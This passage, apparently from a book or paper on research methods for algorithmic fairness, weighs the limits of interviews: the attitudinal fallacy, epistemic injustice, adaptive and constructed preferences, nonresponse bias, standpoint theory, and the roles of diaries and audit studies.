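In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) use this study and others like it to argue generally against inferring what people do from what they say, an error they call the "attitudinal fallacy". (They give the callback rate for Black applicants with a conviction as 14.7%, but University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ex-cons face job barriers* also reports 5%.) Their classic example is Richard LaPiere, who travelled around the United States in the 1930s with a young Chinese couple. Hotels, restaurants and campgrounds refused them only once in 251 visits. When LaPiere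 later asked the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, only one said yes.

People in LaPiere's study behaved better than they said they would, but people in Milwaukee behaved worse, so researchers can't assume that everyone exaggerates their own virtue. Jerolmack and Khan recommend watching people in real situations, though they accept that interviews can reveal people's emotions and moral expectations and help reconstruct past events that no researcher saw.

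Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that asking whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow. Interviews can reveal how people classify others, what they imagine and what they need to see themselves as worthwhile. Observers may also miss important background facts, such as whether someone has a prison record or a family that could help in an emergency. Such facts help explain why a rejection that merely annoys one applicant can be disastrous for another.

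Interviews encourage people to tell a coherent story. After a year of rejections, for instance, an applicant may come to see the first one as part of a pattern, although it seemed unremarkable at the time.

Jerolmack and Khan mainly object to claims about behaviour, while Lamont and Swidler mainly defend claims about meaning, so the two sides disagree less than the title *Talk Is Cheap* suggests. Fairness studies contain both kinds of claim. A job seeker who says that a rejection without a reason feels disrespectful is the best available source on that feeling. A sales manager who says that recruiters try harder for well-known companies is making a claim about behaviour, which should be checked against the recruiters' work.

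Thresholds are a harder case because a person who says they would accept a gap of ten percentage points seems to be predicting their own reaction. Jerolmack and Khan describe factory workers who overstated how often they went to union meetings, apparently because they reported how often they pictured themselves going. A participant setting a threshold may likewise be describing how tolerant they would like to be.

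### Lacking the words, or not being believed

In her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways people can be wronged as sources of knowledge. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make proper sense of an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it, as a result of their group having had little part in shaping the society's ideas. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit.

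Fricker's main example of the first is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she did not know how to describe what had happened and gave "personal reasons" for leaving. The authorities turned her down. She later met other women with similar experiences, and together they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

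The official record in this case was worthless as evidence of what had happened, and a quick interview might have produced the same two words. The remedy was also to talk, but with other women who had been through something similar. This is a strong argument for group discussions, even though some people are more comfortable alone with an interviewer. People can also describe an event without having a name for it. The dating app user did not need the researchers' term "over-exposure" to complain that men kept seeing her profile.

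Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) argues that marginalized people often do have words for their experiences, but that others refuse to learn them, which she calls willful hermeneutical ignorance. Researchers would then have to change how they listen, for example by letting participants correct the labels attached to their remarks, because asking participants to express themselves more clearly would not help.

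Testimonial injustice can affect a study after the interview, when researchers decide which complaints to take seriously. In Amsterdam, the manager of the welfare fraud pilot thought there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council. This remark alone does not prove prejudice, which Fricker's definition requires, but it shows how easily a listener can treat anger as a reason to discount an argument, even though people who have been treated badly will often be angry.

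### Lowered expectations

People may also stop wanting what they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compares this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He calls the results adaptive preferences and stresses that people don't form them intentionally.

Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water but did not complain, because they knew no other way of life. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand water and electricity. A satisfaction survey before the programme would have recorded little dissatisfaction.

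A modest request in a fairness study could also come from lowered expectations. The job seeker who asked for "a decent reject" was in his sixties, and he might have settled for a polite refusal because he no longer expected a job. But in the same answer he said that nobody should be evaluated by age or gender, so he had not given up on the larger demand. A Kiva borrower who calls an interest rate of 38% fair may only mean that the local moneylender charges more.

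Researchers can misuse the idea of adaptive preferences to overrule anybody who is more content than they think reasonable. Serene Khader warns against this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), arguing that people who accept bad conditions may be making the best of poor options, and that outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference should discuss it with the person instead of ignoring what they say. An interviewer could explain what other applicants or borrowers get and then ask again. A changed answer probably means the first one reflected low expectations, but researchers have much less reason to dismiss an answer that stays the same.

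### Answers formed during the interview

Some people have no opinion until somebody asks for one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated the problem with gambles in 1971. One bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. They are worth almost the same on average:

0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95

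0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94

When students chose between bets like these, they often took the safer one, but when they priced each bet, they often put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Choosing seems to draw attention to the odds, and pricing to the size of the prize. Psychologists call such preferences "constructed" because people work them out in response to the question rather than just recalling them.

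People can also give inconsistent answers about fairness. The food charity employee's choices favoured short drives, but her own rules favoured poor neighbourhoods. Both were supposed to answer the same question. If she had been asked it in the same form each time, she might have given the same answer, and the inconsistency would not have shown.

Baruch Fischhoff suggests in *Value Elicitation* (1991) that people are more likely to have ready answers to familiar questions with direct personal consequences. By that standard, researchers should trust a dating app user's complaint about who sees her profile more than her threshold for an acceptable error rate, because she had lived with the profile problem for some time and was first asked about error rates about an hour into a workshop. An opinion formed on the spot can still be a good one, since people form reasonable views by thinking about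 new problems.

### The people who are missing

The people who suffered most are often the least likely to take part. For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues left out parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system. The food charity had no contact details for the people who ate the food. Kaya and Bogers recruited job seekers through the agency's own panel, so they could not reach anyone who had given up on the agency.

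People who don't respond can distort the results in either direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 job seekers (10%) have experienced discrimination. If half of them answer a survey but only 10% of the others do, 50 of the 140 respondents (36%) will report discrimination. If the experience has instead left people unwilling to talk, so that 10% of them and 20% of the others answer, 10 of the 190 respondents (5%) will report it. Sending the same survey to ten times as many people would not bring either result closer to 10%.

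Small samples also make it hard to tell how common a concern or experience is. Three of the nine Danish job seekers brought up feedback from employers. Even if the agency had picked the nine at random, the share of all job seekers who would bring it up could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. If none of the nine had mentioned an experience, as many as 28% of all job seekers might still have had it.

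Interviewers can argue that they are looking for the range of experiences, not their frequency. Greg Guest and colleagues found in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006) that nearly all the themes in 60 interviews with West African women came up in the first 12. That is reassuring for a study of fairly similar people, but it doesn't show what people who weren't invited would have said. A single credible account is enough to show that a harm occurs and that a metric should be able to detect it, but not whether that harm deserves priority over another.

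### Do the people affected know better?

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from Marxist ideas, holds that disadvantaged people can know things about society that others tend to miss. Few standpoint theorists defend its strongest form, which critics often attack, that simply being disadvantaged gives a person superior knowledge. Nancy Hartsock argued in 1983 that people have to achieve a standpoint through political struggle, and Alison Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), rejects the idea that anyone has it automatically.

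The New York experiment counts heavily against the strong form. The Black testers were the direct targets of discrimination, but they usually couldn't tell. Comparing their reports with those of the white testers, who had benefited, revealed the discrimination.

The weak form, that disadvantaged people are better placed to notice certain things and can learn more by comparing experiences, is much more plausible. Carmita Wood and the women she met are a good example. But other people may hold part of the evidence. In Denmark, some job seekers felt that pregnancy or small children had counted against them. Agency employees had heard customers express this kind of preference, which the job seekers could not have known. The job seekers' suspicion gave researchers a reason to look, and the employees' accounts made it more credible.

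If the weak form is right, researchers should treat affected people's complaints as serious hypotheses and not drop them merely because existing data show no disparity. They don't have to accept everyone's account of the cause.

### What repeated contact, diaries and audits can fix

Repeated interviews help most with lowered expectations and answers formed on the spot, because people have time to reconsider and to learn what others receive. They may also build trust. Lamont and Swidler note that in-depth interviewers rarely go back to the same people. But researchers can easily lose touch with participants who become homeless or change their phone number, so the selection problem may get worse. Participants still can't see how employers treated anyone else.

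Community researchers, who belong to the group under study, may reach people who would not speak to a university or an agency. They are also more likely to know the group's own words for a problem. But some people would rather describe a humiliating experience to a stranger than to a neighbour who might repeat it. A community researcher may also assume too quickly that a participant's experience was like their own.

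Diaries make applicants less likely to forget events or to turn them into too neat a story. Applicants can record each application, the reply and their thoughts before they know how the search will end. If researchers pool the diaries, they can also make comparisons that no individual could. For example, 100 older and 100 younger applicants who each record ten applications would provide 1,000 per group. That is enough to detect a gap between callback rates of 30% and 20%, if callbacks are not too concentrated among a few people. The researchers would still have to account for differences in qualifications and in the jobs people applied for.

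Pairing interviews with an audit is the best way to find out whether unequal treatment is real. For example, if interviews with job seekers show that mothers feel disadvantaged, researchers could send employers applications that differ only in whether the applicant mentions small children. If employers respond differently, the researchers can go back to the interviewees and ask which stage of hiring matters most to them and what correction they would want.

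Audits have weaknesses too. Critics worry that testers differ in ways researchers overlook. Pager and colleagues therefore recalculated their results leaving out one tester at a time, and white applicants still did better than Black ones every time. However, their testers were mostly college-educated and their sample of employers included many small firms, so the rates do not show how much discrimination ordinary job seekers in New York faced. An audit also can't show whether a difference is unjust.

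In some areas, researchers can't run this kind of audit. For example, they can't responsibly report invented families to a child welfare agency to see which ones it investigates. They can instead compare interviews with the agency's case files, which would show how it treated families with similar reports. But the files cover only families who came to the agency's attention, and parents who avoid officials for fear of losing their children may well avoid researchers too.
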